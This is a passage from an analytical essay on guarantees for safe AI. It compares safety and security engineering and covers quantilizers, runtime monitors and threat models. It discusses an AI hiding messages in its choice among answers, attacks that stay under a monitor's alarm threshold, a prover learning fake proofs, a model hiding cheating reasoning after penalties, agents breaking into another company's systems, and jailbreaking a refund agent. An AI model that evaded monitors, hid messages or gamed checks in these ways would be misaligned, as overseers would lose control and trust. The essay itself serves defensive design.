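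He also thinks that intuitions from security mislead people about machine learning. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of some neural networks with little loss of performance, or double a model's size without changing anything else. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol, by contrast, will usually make it stop working or become insecure.

Pope thinks the people who attack AI systems are their users. ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its own rules. He also thinks a system can have good values without withstanding every input, since extreme pain or hunger could make almost any person behave badly. He judges a system by whether it tries to avoid inputs that would make it behave badly.

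These arguments are strong where nothing in the process selects for failure. But training can search for gaps without being an intelligent opponent, as it did when Meituan's prover learned to produce fake proofs. Pope's general advice is not to reward bad actions, which he admits is hard. Meituan's repaired check partly supports him, since it greatly reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

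The 99% figure also depends on how developers choose a system. Suppose they train 100 models, one of which behaves badly, and release the model with the highest score. The risk of releasing the bad model is 1% if bad behaviour has no effect on the score, but 100% if it raises the score enough to put that model on top.

Pope wrote when chatbots mostly answered questions. The agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 did so during a test, without a hostile user. Pope had conceded that a badly misaligned system would itself be an adversary, but argued that this future possibility does not make present research adversarial. Yudkowsky and Pope both want to avoid creating hostile systems but disagree about how hard that is.

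One of Pope's objections is that computer security researchers can usually tell whether they have broken something, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about what a failure means. This objection is weaker for formal guarantees, which define in advance what counts as a violation, so outsiders can look for one.

### What safety engineers know

Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the necessary limits on how its parts behave, which is possible even if every part works as specified. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software treated the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Multiplying the failure rates of the parts would not have predicted this loss.

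Like Leveson, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, look at the whole system, including the people around it. They have worked on critical systems for decades, and they describe how engineers develop a system such as an autopilot in eight steps, which they repeat as they discover new hazards:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the ways sensors fail.
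2. State what the system must do.
3. Look for hazards, such as an unexpected dive.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build the system and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Assemble an assurance case, a structured argument that all this is enough.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in verification, even though engineers check flight software mainly through reviews and tests and seldom prove it correct. They trace the accidents to the fifth step, and often from there to earlier ones. Their example is MCAS, an automatic system on Boeing's 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down on the reading of a single sensor. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Proving that the software met its requirements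 would not have prevented the crashes, because they happened when engineers had not dealt with the hazard of that sensor failing.

They say guaranteed safe AI covers only three of the eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It leaves out the search for hazards, the check on the requirements and the assurance case, which they consider the hardest and most prone to failure.

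Aviation's good record on verification may not carry over to systems that attackers search for flaws. A bug that appears only under a one-in-a-billion combination of inputs may never affect a flight, but attackers who could choose the inputs could exploit it. The record therefore does not show that reviews and tests would be enough against them.

Safety engineers also set numerical targets, such as a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per hour. Testing alone cannot confirm such a rate, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for one machine. Engineers rely instead on detailed knowledge of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody has this knowledge of systems built with machine learning, and that random tests and mock attacks give very low confidence. They recommend adding simpler,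 well-understood components that check what the learned system does.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes the proposal as safety engineering for highly capable AI systems. But she also calls it high-security containment for systems that may be able to manipulate people or copy themselves elsewhere. She wants a proof that an answer is the only correct one, because a system choosing among several correct answers could hide a message in its choice. Engineers worried only about accidents would not need that proof.

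Ammann thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids, but not open conversation. She also excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles. Excluding them is reasonable, since nobody can model unknown physics, and it resembles the limit on attackers in a design-basis threat. But many dangerous systems still fall within the limit. Rowhammer exploited known physics of memory chips that software models had left out, and an AI system could exploit similar gaps without discovering any new physics.

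### What security engineers know

Security engineers invite outsiders to attack their designs, often for years. Safety engineers have fewer opportunities to test their designs against natural hazards in this way. The philosophical paper *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that claims about security should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories did and Imre Lakatos thought mathematics did. It presents its own theory as open to counterexamples too.

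Bloomfield and Rushby also cite Lakatos, who valued a proof more for the doubts it raises than for the belief it produces. Their method keeps a record of reviewers' objections to each step of an assurance case, and the engineers must answer each one or accept it as a remaining risk. These reviewers usually have less reason to keep looking for flaws than an attacker who profits from them.

Constant attack has improved security, but its record is still poor, and proofs have not prevented attacks on what the proofs left out. Security claims are also hard to test because, as Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. A year without a break-in may mean that the defences work or that nobody tried.

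Herley argues that security measures therefore accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident. This does not prove that the password was secure, and a break-in would not have proved that everybody needs a longer one.

The same asymmetry affects the assumptions behind a proof. If a cryptographer wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack will expose the mistake. If she wrongly assumes that they can, nothing will ever expose it, and users may spend resources on protection they do not need. Herley does not consider this a defect in proofs that a measure is sufficient. A guarantee for an AI system is a claim of sufficiency, so his criticism applies mainly to long lists of supposedly essential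 precautions rather than to such guarantees.

In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot also found little agreement on what a science of security should look like. Safety engineers can compare safeguards by how much each lowers a failure rate, but security engineers have no accepted equivalent.

| | Safety engineering | Security engineering |
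|---|---|---|
| Usual question | How often will this fail? | Can anybody make this fail? |
| A year without failure | Limits the likely failure rate | Means little unless skilled people were trying |
| Publishing a weakness | Helps others avoid it | Helps defenders and attackers |
| Choosing among defences | Compare the reduction in risk | No accepted way to rank them |

### Using both disciplines

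In *AI Safety and Security*, McDermid (2025) dates safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s. McDermid observes that people have long known that security flaws can cause accidents, but that the two disciplines have not been well integrated. Both now face problems with machine learning.

Safety engineering and security engineering can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose two filters screen dangerous requests to an AI system. Filter A stops all of them except those that contain an odd phrase, which ordinary users include once in a million requests. Filter B misses one request in 1,000 at random, whatever the wording. Ordinary users get past filter B 1,000 times as often as filter A. An attacker who knows the phrase gets past filter A every time but needs about 1,000 tries to get past filter B.

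Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that safety work usually minimises the average loss over fairly stable conditions, while security work minimises the largest loss an adversary can cause.

Qi and colleagues warn against neglecting either safety or security. People who think only about determined attackers may reject easy measures that would prevent many accidents. Training language models to refuse harmful requests, for example, reduces accidental harm even though attackers can get around it. Neglecting security is also common. In one of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama models, the word "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times. American medical-device makers already had to manage safety risks, but the regulator still had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to get them to consider cybersecurity.

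The disciplines are also worth keeping distinct for practical reasons. When American officials considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, they often found safety measures easier to share than security measures, whose details could expose weaknesses at home.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) illustrate the distinction in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* by comparing two ways to detect changes to a message in transit. A checksum is a short number that anyone can calculate from the message, while calculating an authentication code also requires a secret key. At 32 bits, each misses about one in 4.3 billion random corruptions. But an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum, whereas without the key he has only one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing the right authentication code.

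Lin and colleagues go too far in concluding that neither discipline can make up for deficiencies in the other, because the authentication code in their own example does both jobs almost equally well. Their conclusion holds for their other examples, though. Protecting a medical system against intruders, for instance, does not correct errors in its training data.

### Hazards that fit neither category

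The sources distinguish safety from security in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby define safety by the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security by the harm its surroundings may do to the system. Lin and colleagues use safety for accidents and security for deliberate attacks. The Royal Society (2026), introducing a journal issue on AI in critical systems, includes resistance to "malicious or inadvertent perturbations" under security.

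The planner that Tian and colleagues studied had no intent, so its failures would be a safety problem under Lin and colleagues' definition. An engineer who relied on that classification and measured the model's average error would have missed them. At least three other kinds of hazard also don't fit neatly into either safety or security.

#### Random faults that engineers treat as hostile

A damaged sensor or computer may keep transmitting but send different figures to different parts of an aircraft, as a liar might. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed such faults in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), and engineers now call them Byzantine faults.

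Suppose computer A reports an aircraft's altitude to computers B and C. Because of a fault, it sends 3,000 feet to B and 9,000 feet to C. When B and C compare figures, B detects the mismatch but cannot determine whether A or C is faulty.

A fourth computer, D, solves the problem if only one of the four is faulty. B, C and D each collect three figures, one directly from A and two passed on by the others, and accept whichever occurs at least twice. If A is faulty, the other three all hold the same figures, so they make the same decision. If one of the receivers is faulty, the other two each have A's true figure twice, so they accept it. In general, it takes at least 3m + 1 computers to tolerate m faulty ones.

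This method borrows from both disciplines. The proof covers any behavior by a faulty computer, as a security proof would, because nobody can list all the ways a computer might break. The choice of m depends on failure rates, as in safety engineering. If each of the four computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others, two or more will fail on about one flight in 17 million. But an attacker who found a flaw in software that all four share could corrupt them all at once.

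#### Bacteria that adapt without intent

Bacteria adapt to drugs without planning, because the survivors multiply. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million happens to resist drug A and, independently, one in 100 million happens to resist drug B. An infection of a billion bacteria then contains about ten that resist each drug, but the chance that it contains one that resists both is only one in 10 million.

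If a patient takes drug A alone, the ten resistant bacteria can multiply to a billion. About ten of those will also resist drug B, so switching to drug B later will fail. Taking both drugs together would almost certainly have killed the infection. This is one reason doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once.

The bacteria become resistant to the drugs one at a time, just as the searcher in the chemical plant got past the valve and then the scrubber, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not anyone intends harm.

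#### Attackers with small budgets

Many attackers are far weaker than the worst case security engineers imagine. A password of six random lowercase letters, the length Herley used, has about 309 million possibilities. Someone who can make ten guesses a day on a shop's website has a 0.02% chance of finding it in 15 years. If they steal the shop's scrambled password file and can test a billion guesses a second, they will find it within about a third of a second.

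Both are deliberate attackers with the same goal, so a definition based on intent groups them together. The rarity of the right password protects well against the person guessing on the website, as it does against random errors. Qi and colleagues note that users who try to make a chatbot misbehave out of curiosity or for fun are another unclear case. These users search for weaknesses but usually give up quickly.

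### Four questions to ask instead

Since the labels do not reliably lead to the right methods, it is more useful to ask four questions about each hazard.

Some hazards, such as bacteria, attackers and planners, respond to the defence, so repairing one weakness may only lead them to another. The sea doesn't respond to a sea wall, so repairs keep working and old records remain useful.

**Does it get feedback?** In the chemical plant, feedback cut the search from hundreds of thousands of tries to about 20.

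The number of tries a searcher gets depends on time, money, computing power and the limits the defender sets. With few tries and little feedback, even a hostile searcher may be no more dangerous than random failures.

Whether a search exploits a gap in a guarantee depends on what the search selects for. A planner that minimises a cost function has no use for errors that overestimate the cost of dangerous actions, whereas a burglar looks for any way in, regardless of the owner's losses.

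The researchers disagree on these questions. Yudkowsky and Pope mainly disagree about how hard it is to train AI systems whose goals lie outside the gap. Omohundro assumes that the system will search thoroughly and tries to leave it no gaps. Ammann excludes systems that could exploit new physics, which limits how powerful a search the guarantee has to withstand.

### Three cases

The developers of a controller for an electricity grid with 200 transmission lines might prove, relative to their world model, that no line will overload even if any one line fails. The grid may face bad weather, or its operator may let a powerful planner decide how to run it. A third case is a customer-service agent that hostile members of the public can use.

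| | Weather | Strong planner | Hostile users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the defence? | No | Yes, it plans around new limits | Yes |
| Gets feedback? | No | Yes, from the model, but little from the grid | Yes, from the agent's replies |
| How many tries? | A few storms a year | Possibly millions a day | Thousands a day or more |
| Does what it seeks lie in the gap? | It seeks nothing | Where an error makes danger look cheap | Yes, for a small minority |

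#### The grid and the weather

The proof does not cover two lines failing together. If each line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any day, and failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same day about once every 14 years.

Storms can break that assumption even with no adversary. If each line fails just as often on average, but only on the ten stormiest days of the year, two or more lines will fail on the same day about 1.7 times a year, which is more than 20 times as often as before.

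Safety engineering is well suited to guarantees about power lines that fail together in storms. Engineers can use weather records to estimate how often lines fail together, then extend the proof to cover the most likely combinations. Which lines fail in the next storm does not depend on which combinations the proof omits. Engineers still have to update their estimates as the climate changes.

#### The same grid with a strong planner

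Suppose the world model allows 1,000 megawatts on a power line, but on hot days more than 950 makes the line sag towards the trees below. Human operators used to exceed 950 megawatts for ten hours a year, about half an hour of it in hot weather. If one hot hour above 950 megawatts in 1,000 leads to a failure, the line will fail this way about once in 2,000 years.

The line happens to carry cheap electricity, so a planner that minimises costs loads it to 1,000 megawatts for 3,000 hours a year. If the same share of those hours is hot, the line spends 150 hot hours a year above its true limit and fails about once in seven years. The line and the error in the model have not changed, but the old failure rate is now too low by a factor of 300.

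The planner tries thousands of plans in the model and favours those with low estimated costs. It is not hostile, and it gets no feedback from the real line until something goes wrong. If the engineers correct the line's limit, the planner may shift the load to another line whose limit is too high. But a limit that is too low will only cost money, and nothing in the planner's objective leads it to attack parts of the system that do not affect its costs.

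This case needs both disciplines. Safety engineers can measure how often the grid fails, but they need to measure it under the planner's choices instead of the old operators'. They also need the security engineer's habit of asking which errors a search would favour, so that they can check the limits on cheap lines first.

The answers change again if the planner also learns from the real grid, because lower costs would reward it for overloading the line long before a failure penalised it. If it were an AI system with broader goals and something to gain by disabling the verifier, it would benefit from finding far more of the gaps.

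#### An agent that hostile users can reach

Suppose an online shop lets customers ask an AI agent for refunds. The agent's developers have proved that it never refunds more than the customer paid, according to the shop's records. The proof assumes that the records are correct, but an unusual request can make the agent change them.

If the shop has a million conversations a day, and an ordinary customer triggers the flaw by accident once in 100 million conversations, the flaw will be triggered by accident about once every 100 days. Suppose also that 100 hostile users each make 20 attempts a day, and that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. Their attempts make up a tiny share of the conversations, but on any day there is an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. On average, the first success takes less than six days.

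Once somebody finds a request that works, they can post it online, and other people will need only one try. The estimate of one success every few days then no longer holds. If the shop limits each user to five attempts a day, it lowers the daily chance of the first discovery to about 5%. This gives the shop time to find and repair the flaw, as long as attackers cannot easily open more accounts.

The shop should therefore plan for a successful attack, as a security engineer would. Safety methods still help with users who aren't attacking the system. A filter that stops curious customers and honest mistakes is worth having even if determined attackers can get past it, and the shop can measure how well the filter works on ordinary users.

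## What must a guarantee contain if something will search it for gaps?

Hostile customers can get around the online shop's proof about refunds by making the agent change the records. The developers could extend the proof to cover wrong records, limit the agent's choice of actions, watch for changes that the model doesn't predict, or state how strong an attack the guarantee assumes. Only some of these measures would also help against a natural hazard such as a storm.

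### Covering every behaviour

The grid's planner caused trouble because the model put a line's limit at 1,000 megawatts, when the true limit on hot days was 950. Suppose the engineers don't know the true limit but are sure it is never below 900. They can write a model that allows any limit from 900 to 1,000, and require the proof to hold for all of them. The planner can then never load the line above 900 megawatts. The proof doesn't depend on how often anything happens, so it still holds when the planner uses the line for 3,000 hours a year instead of the ten hours that human operators used it.

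This protection lowers the line's assumed capacity by a tenth, even on cold days when the line could safely carry the full load. Extending the proof to storms means planning for several lines failing together. A grid with 200 lines has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three, and the operator has to keep enough spare capacity for the worst of them. The proof then holds whether a storm, a planner or a saboteur brings the lines down.

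### Do proofs about symbols apply to the world?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to check its landing software for design errors in every state the software could reach from permitted inputs. The tool proved nothing about the landing itself, which could still have failed because of a short circuit. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software. Since about half of those missions have failed, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

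Dickson thinks the most worrying AI risks are too complex to model. He argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Nora Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A sound model never rules out something that can happen. For example, a model can correctly show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. She argues that scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body. They could compare every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. Because this test overapproximates what can infect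 people, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Ammann answers the demand for precision, but someone still has to establish that the model is sound. Dickson notes that DNA can also do harm without a virus, if someone inserts it directly into human cells. A test of whether viruses can enter cells would not cover that. Another of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot trained entirely in a simulation, where three extra springs represented the soft rubber of the bat. She acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the springs' error. The simulation was therefore a good approximation but not a proven overapproximation.

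Steve Omohundro suggests that a safety board could list the permitted DNA sequences and the synthesis machine would reject all others. A proof would then have to show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list, without modeling any biology. This is much easier to prove, but researchers could not make a new sequence until the board approved it, and the board could still make mistakes.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal, doubts that anyone can build a model that is both sound and useful. A model that allows anything to happen is sound but useless, because it cannot show that any action is safe. Another critic asked Ammann how she would overapproximate human psychology. If the model allows a person to respond to a message in any way, then every message might lead to disaster and the verifier can approve none. The robot arm's model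 avoided this problem because human movement has a plausible speed limit, but nobody has a comparable limit for persuasion.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, funds research on this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple worked at ARIA when he co-wrote the proposal. Hatfield-Dodds called the approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration. In early 2025 a supporter replied that projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests, but agreed that no compelling demonstrations existed yet.

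### When the overapproximation omits something

Suppose a proof rests on 50 assumptions, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is 39%. If a false assumption matters on only one in 10,000 ordinary occasions, the risk per occasion is about 1 in 20,000. But someone who can test the assumptions one by one, and needs only one to be false, has a 39% chance of success. With ten assumptions, that chance falls to about 10%. In absolute terms, removing assumptions therefore reduces the risk from a searcher much more than it reduces the risk of an accident.

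A planner also makes some omissions worse, because the best plans often lie at the edge of what the proof allows. The grid's planner will load the cheap line to exactly 900 megawatts for thousands of hours. If an exceptional heatwave lowers the true limit to 880, the line will probably be overloaded then. Human operators who rarely went near the limit would usually have been safe. Engineers should therefore measure most carefully at the boundaries where the planner's best plans are likely to lie.

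### Choosing at random from the better actions

Developers can weaken the search instead of improving the model. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety organisation the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises the quantilizer, a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher. The designers start with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human operator might take, weighted by how likely the operator is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by predicted value and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

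An action that makes up a share p of ordinary behaviour can make up at most p/q of the top fraction q. A quantilizer with q = 1%, which picks at random from that fraction, therefore makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, and causes at most 100 times as much expected harm. The designers do not need to know which actions are harmful. As *Embedded Agency* points out, they can rely on a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it.

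Suppose the operators of the chemical plant send each of the million commands equally often, and the model wrongly ranks the dangerous one, 483920, as the best. A planner that always takes the top command will send it immediately. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the top 10,000 commands, so it sends 483920 with probability 1 in 10,000 per decision. The table is for a hundred commands a day and normally distributed true values. The value gained is in standard deviations above the average command.

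| Fraction q | Average value gained | Chance of a gas release per decision | Average time to the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary operation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 27 years |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.7 years |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 days |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 days |

With q = 1%, the bound on the expected number of releases reaches one after 10,000 decisions, so it no longer limits the chance of at least one release. If the decisions are independent, that chance is 63% by then.

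Taylor showed that no other strategy does better under the same limit on harm. A planner that draws 100 ordinary commands and picks the best also makes any command at most 100 times as likely, but gains 2.5 on average instead of 2.7.

The best safe command would gain about 4.9, so the quantilizer gives up a great deal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers not to be worthwhile because they restrict all of an agent's planning. It describes another limit, training a system without updates based on outcomes beyond a short time horizon, and cites experiments in which such training, combined with approval feedback, avoided cheating that takes several steps. Whether a quantilizer is worthwhile depends on the task. An operator who already makes a profit from ordinary commands might accept a gain of 2.7 if an accident would be catastrophic.

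#### Decisions that build on each other

The bound is weaker when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and operators take each one 1% of the time, so that all three happen together once in a million attempts. If a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses each action separately, the harmful action might make up the entire top 1% at every step, and the quantilizer would then cause the disaster every time. If it ranks complete three-step plans instead, the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000.

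*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to policies, which are rules for choosing an action in every situation. It gives an algorithm for a class of problems where the designers do not know one of the penalties. Ranking whole policies avoids multiplying the bound at each step, but it requires a trusted distribution over those policies.

Trusted distributions are hard to find even for single actions, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where they would come from. Records of human operators are one source. On the grid, operators exceeded 950 megawatts for ten hours a year. If a quantilizer with q = 1% chose the load each hour, it could exceed that level for up to 1,000 hours a year. By the earlier figures, the line would then fail once in 20 years, compared with once in seven under the unrestricted planner and once in 2,000 under the operators.

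#### Hidden benefits and a small experiment

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the guarantee in a form that helps with choosing q. Suppose the predicted value leaves out some damage, and human operators cause at most $10 of it per decision on average. A quantilizer with q = 1% then causes at most $1,000 of it per decision on average, so it is sure to beat imitating the operators only if its predicted value exceeds theirs by more than $990.

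The guarantee fails if ordinary actions can also do unlimited hidden good. Suppose half of the operators' actions each do $1,000 of hidden good and the other half each do $1,000 of hidden harm. The average hidden effect is zero, so the operators look harmless. But the top 1% may contain only harmful actions, and the quantilizer would then cause $1,000 of harm every time. Carey proves that if the hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the operators gives a guarantee. If only the hidden harm is limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the operators or maximising the predicted value, not from a quantilizer.

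Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the stated reward differed from the real goal. In one, the real goal was to keep a hopping robot upright and moving forward, but the stated reward was for leaning forward, so a program that maximised the reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat such maximisers in all three games. However, only the quantilizer with q = 1% in the hopping game did substantially better than imitation, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. A small q leaves little data to learn from. The top 1% is about 38 of the 3,835 recorded hopping games and about four of the 380 pinball games.

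Quantilizers limit harm from the system's own planning, but not from a storm. A hostile customer who can try thousands of times will use up the bound the same way a long run of ordinary decisions would.

### Answers that leave no choice

Ammann proposes proving that an answer is the only correct one, which limits the AI system more strictly. Suppose a delivery company asks an AI system for a route that meets its requirements, and 1,024 routes do. The system could use its choice among them to send a hidden message of 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Over a hundred such requests, it could send 1,000 bits. If only one route meets the requirements, and a verifier confirms this, the system can only answer or decline, which sends at most one bit per request.

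Designers can often make an answer unique by adding a rule, such as asking for the cheapest route and breaking ties alphabetically. But proving that no cheaper route exists is much harder than checking that a given route works. Where such a proof is impractical, Ammann suggests setting an upper limit on how much information the choice can carry.

The one-bit limit holds only if the answer is the only information that gets out. If the system can also choose which second of a minute to answer in, it can send almost six more bits. The operator can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time, much as programmers use constant-time code to protect secret keys.

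Proofs of uniqueness protect against a system that would misuse its freedom to choose among correct answers, but not against a mistake in the model, because the only correct answer in a wrong model may still be dangerous in reality.

### Penalising uncertainty

Developers can also make a planner avoid plans about which the model is uncertain. A common method is to train several models and lower a plan's score when their predictions disagree. This makes the planner less likely to exploit errors that only one model makes.

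But the models may make the same error, especially if they learned from the same records. *When World Models Lie* describes a test with a simulated car whose world model had learned from 1,500 trips. The researchers added a slippery zone in which the car moved one and a half times as fast as in training. One of the safety filters they tested treated disagreement among a group of predictors as a sign of danger. The disagreement stayed below the filter's threshold until the car hit an obstacle, because the predictors all agreed on the wrong speed.

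The same filter was too cautious in a harder task, where a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers disturbed the model's timing, the filter had the lowest failure rate of any method, but it often stopped the robot from finishing because it treated many unfamiliar situations as unsafe. Such penalties therefore help against errors that differ between models, whether a natural hazard or a planner exposes them, but a planner can still find the errors that all the models share.

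### Monitors and fallback controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues want a runtime monitor to check the world model during operation. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. A monitor is still useful because the proof covers only what happens if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it still is, as a tide gauge can show that the sea is approaching the height a wall was built for. The objection does apply to people who treat a proof as unconditional, and it makes "guarantee" a questionable name for something that needs another layer of protection.

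A monitor is useful only if the system can do something safe when the model fails. Ammann describes a setup where an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler one takes over when necessary. The proof only has to show that the simpler controller can still recover after the next step or two, not that every plan of the advanced controller is safe.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, its simple fallback controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the system checks the distance to obstacles every tenth of a second. The car needs 40 metres to stop and covers 2 metres between checks. With 43 metres to an obstacle, the advanced controller may continue for one more step. With 41 metres left, the fallback controller must brake immediately, because the next step would leave only 39. If ice reduces braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 67 metres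 to stop and will hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. The fallback controller has its own world model, which can also have gaps.

#### Adjusting caution to observed errors

*When World Models Lie* presents a monitor that does not rely on the model's own uncertainty. At each step, the monitor compares the state the model predicted with the state inferred from the cameras. It uses the size of recent errors to draw a region around the next prediction, then judges safety by the worst state in that region. If that state looks too dangerous, a cautious controller takes over. When the model is reliable, the region shrinks and the robot can work normally.

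In the slippery zone, the error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the system steered away in time. The researchers also tested an arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded throws in 480 runs. When the camera images reached the model late, the best competing method prevented only half as many failures as the system did.

The accompanying theorem limits how often the model's error exceeds the radius of the region. With the settings for the simulated arm, it gives 95% confidence that this happens in no more than about 30% of steps in the long run. It assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and it doesn't limit how large the error is when it exceeds the radius. The researchers say that the method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

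That statistical limit is useful when errors arise by chance. An attacker who knew which steps were uncovered could concentrate the harm there.

#### Searching the monitor

An attacker can also stay below the monitor's threshold. Suppose the alarm sounds if a robot's observed position differs from the prediction by more than 10 centimetres in one step. Errors of 5 centimetres in random directions would typically add up to about 32 centimetres over 40 steps. An attacker who shifts the sensor's readings by a further 5 centimetres in the same direction at each step moves the apparent position by 2 metres over the same 40 steps without setting off the alarm. A second check that compares the current position with a prediction from 40 steps ago would catch this, but the attacker could then look for a way around that check too. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of attacks that a series of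 individually safe steps can still form an unsafe path.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that erase their secret keys when they detect tampering, so that they could no longer sign false readings as genuine. This would stop somebody who opens the sensor, but not somebody who puts a misleading picture in front of it.

An attacker can also target the fallback. If a monitor stops a delivery robot whenever its observations look strange, a vandal can stop the robot by making them look strange. For a car on a railway crossing, even stopping is dangerous. Engineers therefore need to test what happens when somebody deliberately triggers the fallback at the worst possible moment.

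Monitors work best against hazards that don't adapt to them and that give some warning, such as a power line that sags gradually in the heat. They are also useful against a planner that exploits the model's errors, as long as the planner gains nothing from deceiving the monitor. If developers reward a system for avoiding alarms, training may select for behaviour that the monitor misses. When OpenAI penalised a model for openly reasoning about cheating, the model learned to hide that reasoning.

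### Stating the assumed searcher

None of these measures stops every search, so a guarantee should also state which searches it covers. Cryptographers do this with a threat model, and nuclear plants do it with a design-basis threat for their guards. AI developers could do the same, and also state when each assumption no longer holds.

Suppose the chemical plant's engineers have shown that at most one command in a million is dangerous. They could then promise that an attacker has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a gas release, under the following conditions.

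| Subject | What the guarantee assumes | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | The attacker can send at most 1,000 commands before the plant locks him out | The operator raises the limit |
| Feedback | He learns only whether gas escaped | Readings from the valve become public |
| Access | He has no copy of the controller | Somebody steals or publishes it |
| Capability | He cannot tell dangerous commands from safe ones without trying them | New tools can find them from the plant's design |

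If any condition fails, the 0.1% figure may be far too low, because better feedback or a copy of the controller makes the search much faster. The list of conditions is a model of the attacker, so it can also omit something. The safest approach is to assume that the attacker knows everything except a few named secrets, as cryptographers usually do.

Operators can enforce a limit on tries and keep some information private. Capability is harder to specify, because attackers get better tools over time. Suppose a guarantee assumes that nobody can afford more than a million tries, and the cost of a try halves every four months. Two years later the same money buys 64 million tries. The guarantee should therefore include a review date, even if nothing in the plant changes. Flood estimates need review too, but an outdated estimate doesn't make a flood more likely, whereas an outdated guarantee can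 attract attackers.

#### Expiry

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Shorter periods make the proof easier but require more frequent checks. They also expect verification to take less work once good specifications and tools exist, because developers can reuse them for new systems.

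Renewing a guarantee does not by itself reduce the total risk. With a chance of model error of one in 10,000 per step, the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound is 90.5% for 1,000 steps and 99% for 100. Ten periods of 100 steps still give 90.5% overall. Renewal helps if engineers use each period to compare the model with what happened, correct it, and look for new ways to attack the system.

A guarantee must also specify which assumptions to check. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes a self-driving car that has to notice when visibility falls below the conditions engineers tested and work out what this means for safe driving. Zou warns that sensors, planners, simulations, monitors and safety arguments may all use different definitions of the operating limits. If the planner's proof assumes 150 metres of visibility and the monitor sounds an alarm only below 100,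 the car can drive in 120 metres of visibility with neither a valid proof nor a warning. A shared list of assumptions would prevent this, whether the cause is fog or someone interfering with the sensors.

#### Inviting attacks on the assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in written assumptions because regulators and the public can challenge them, as regulators already do in other industries. If something will search the guarantee for gaps, developers could also pay outsiders to try to break each assumption, and suspend the guarantee if somebody succeeds.

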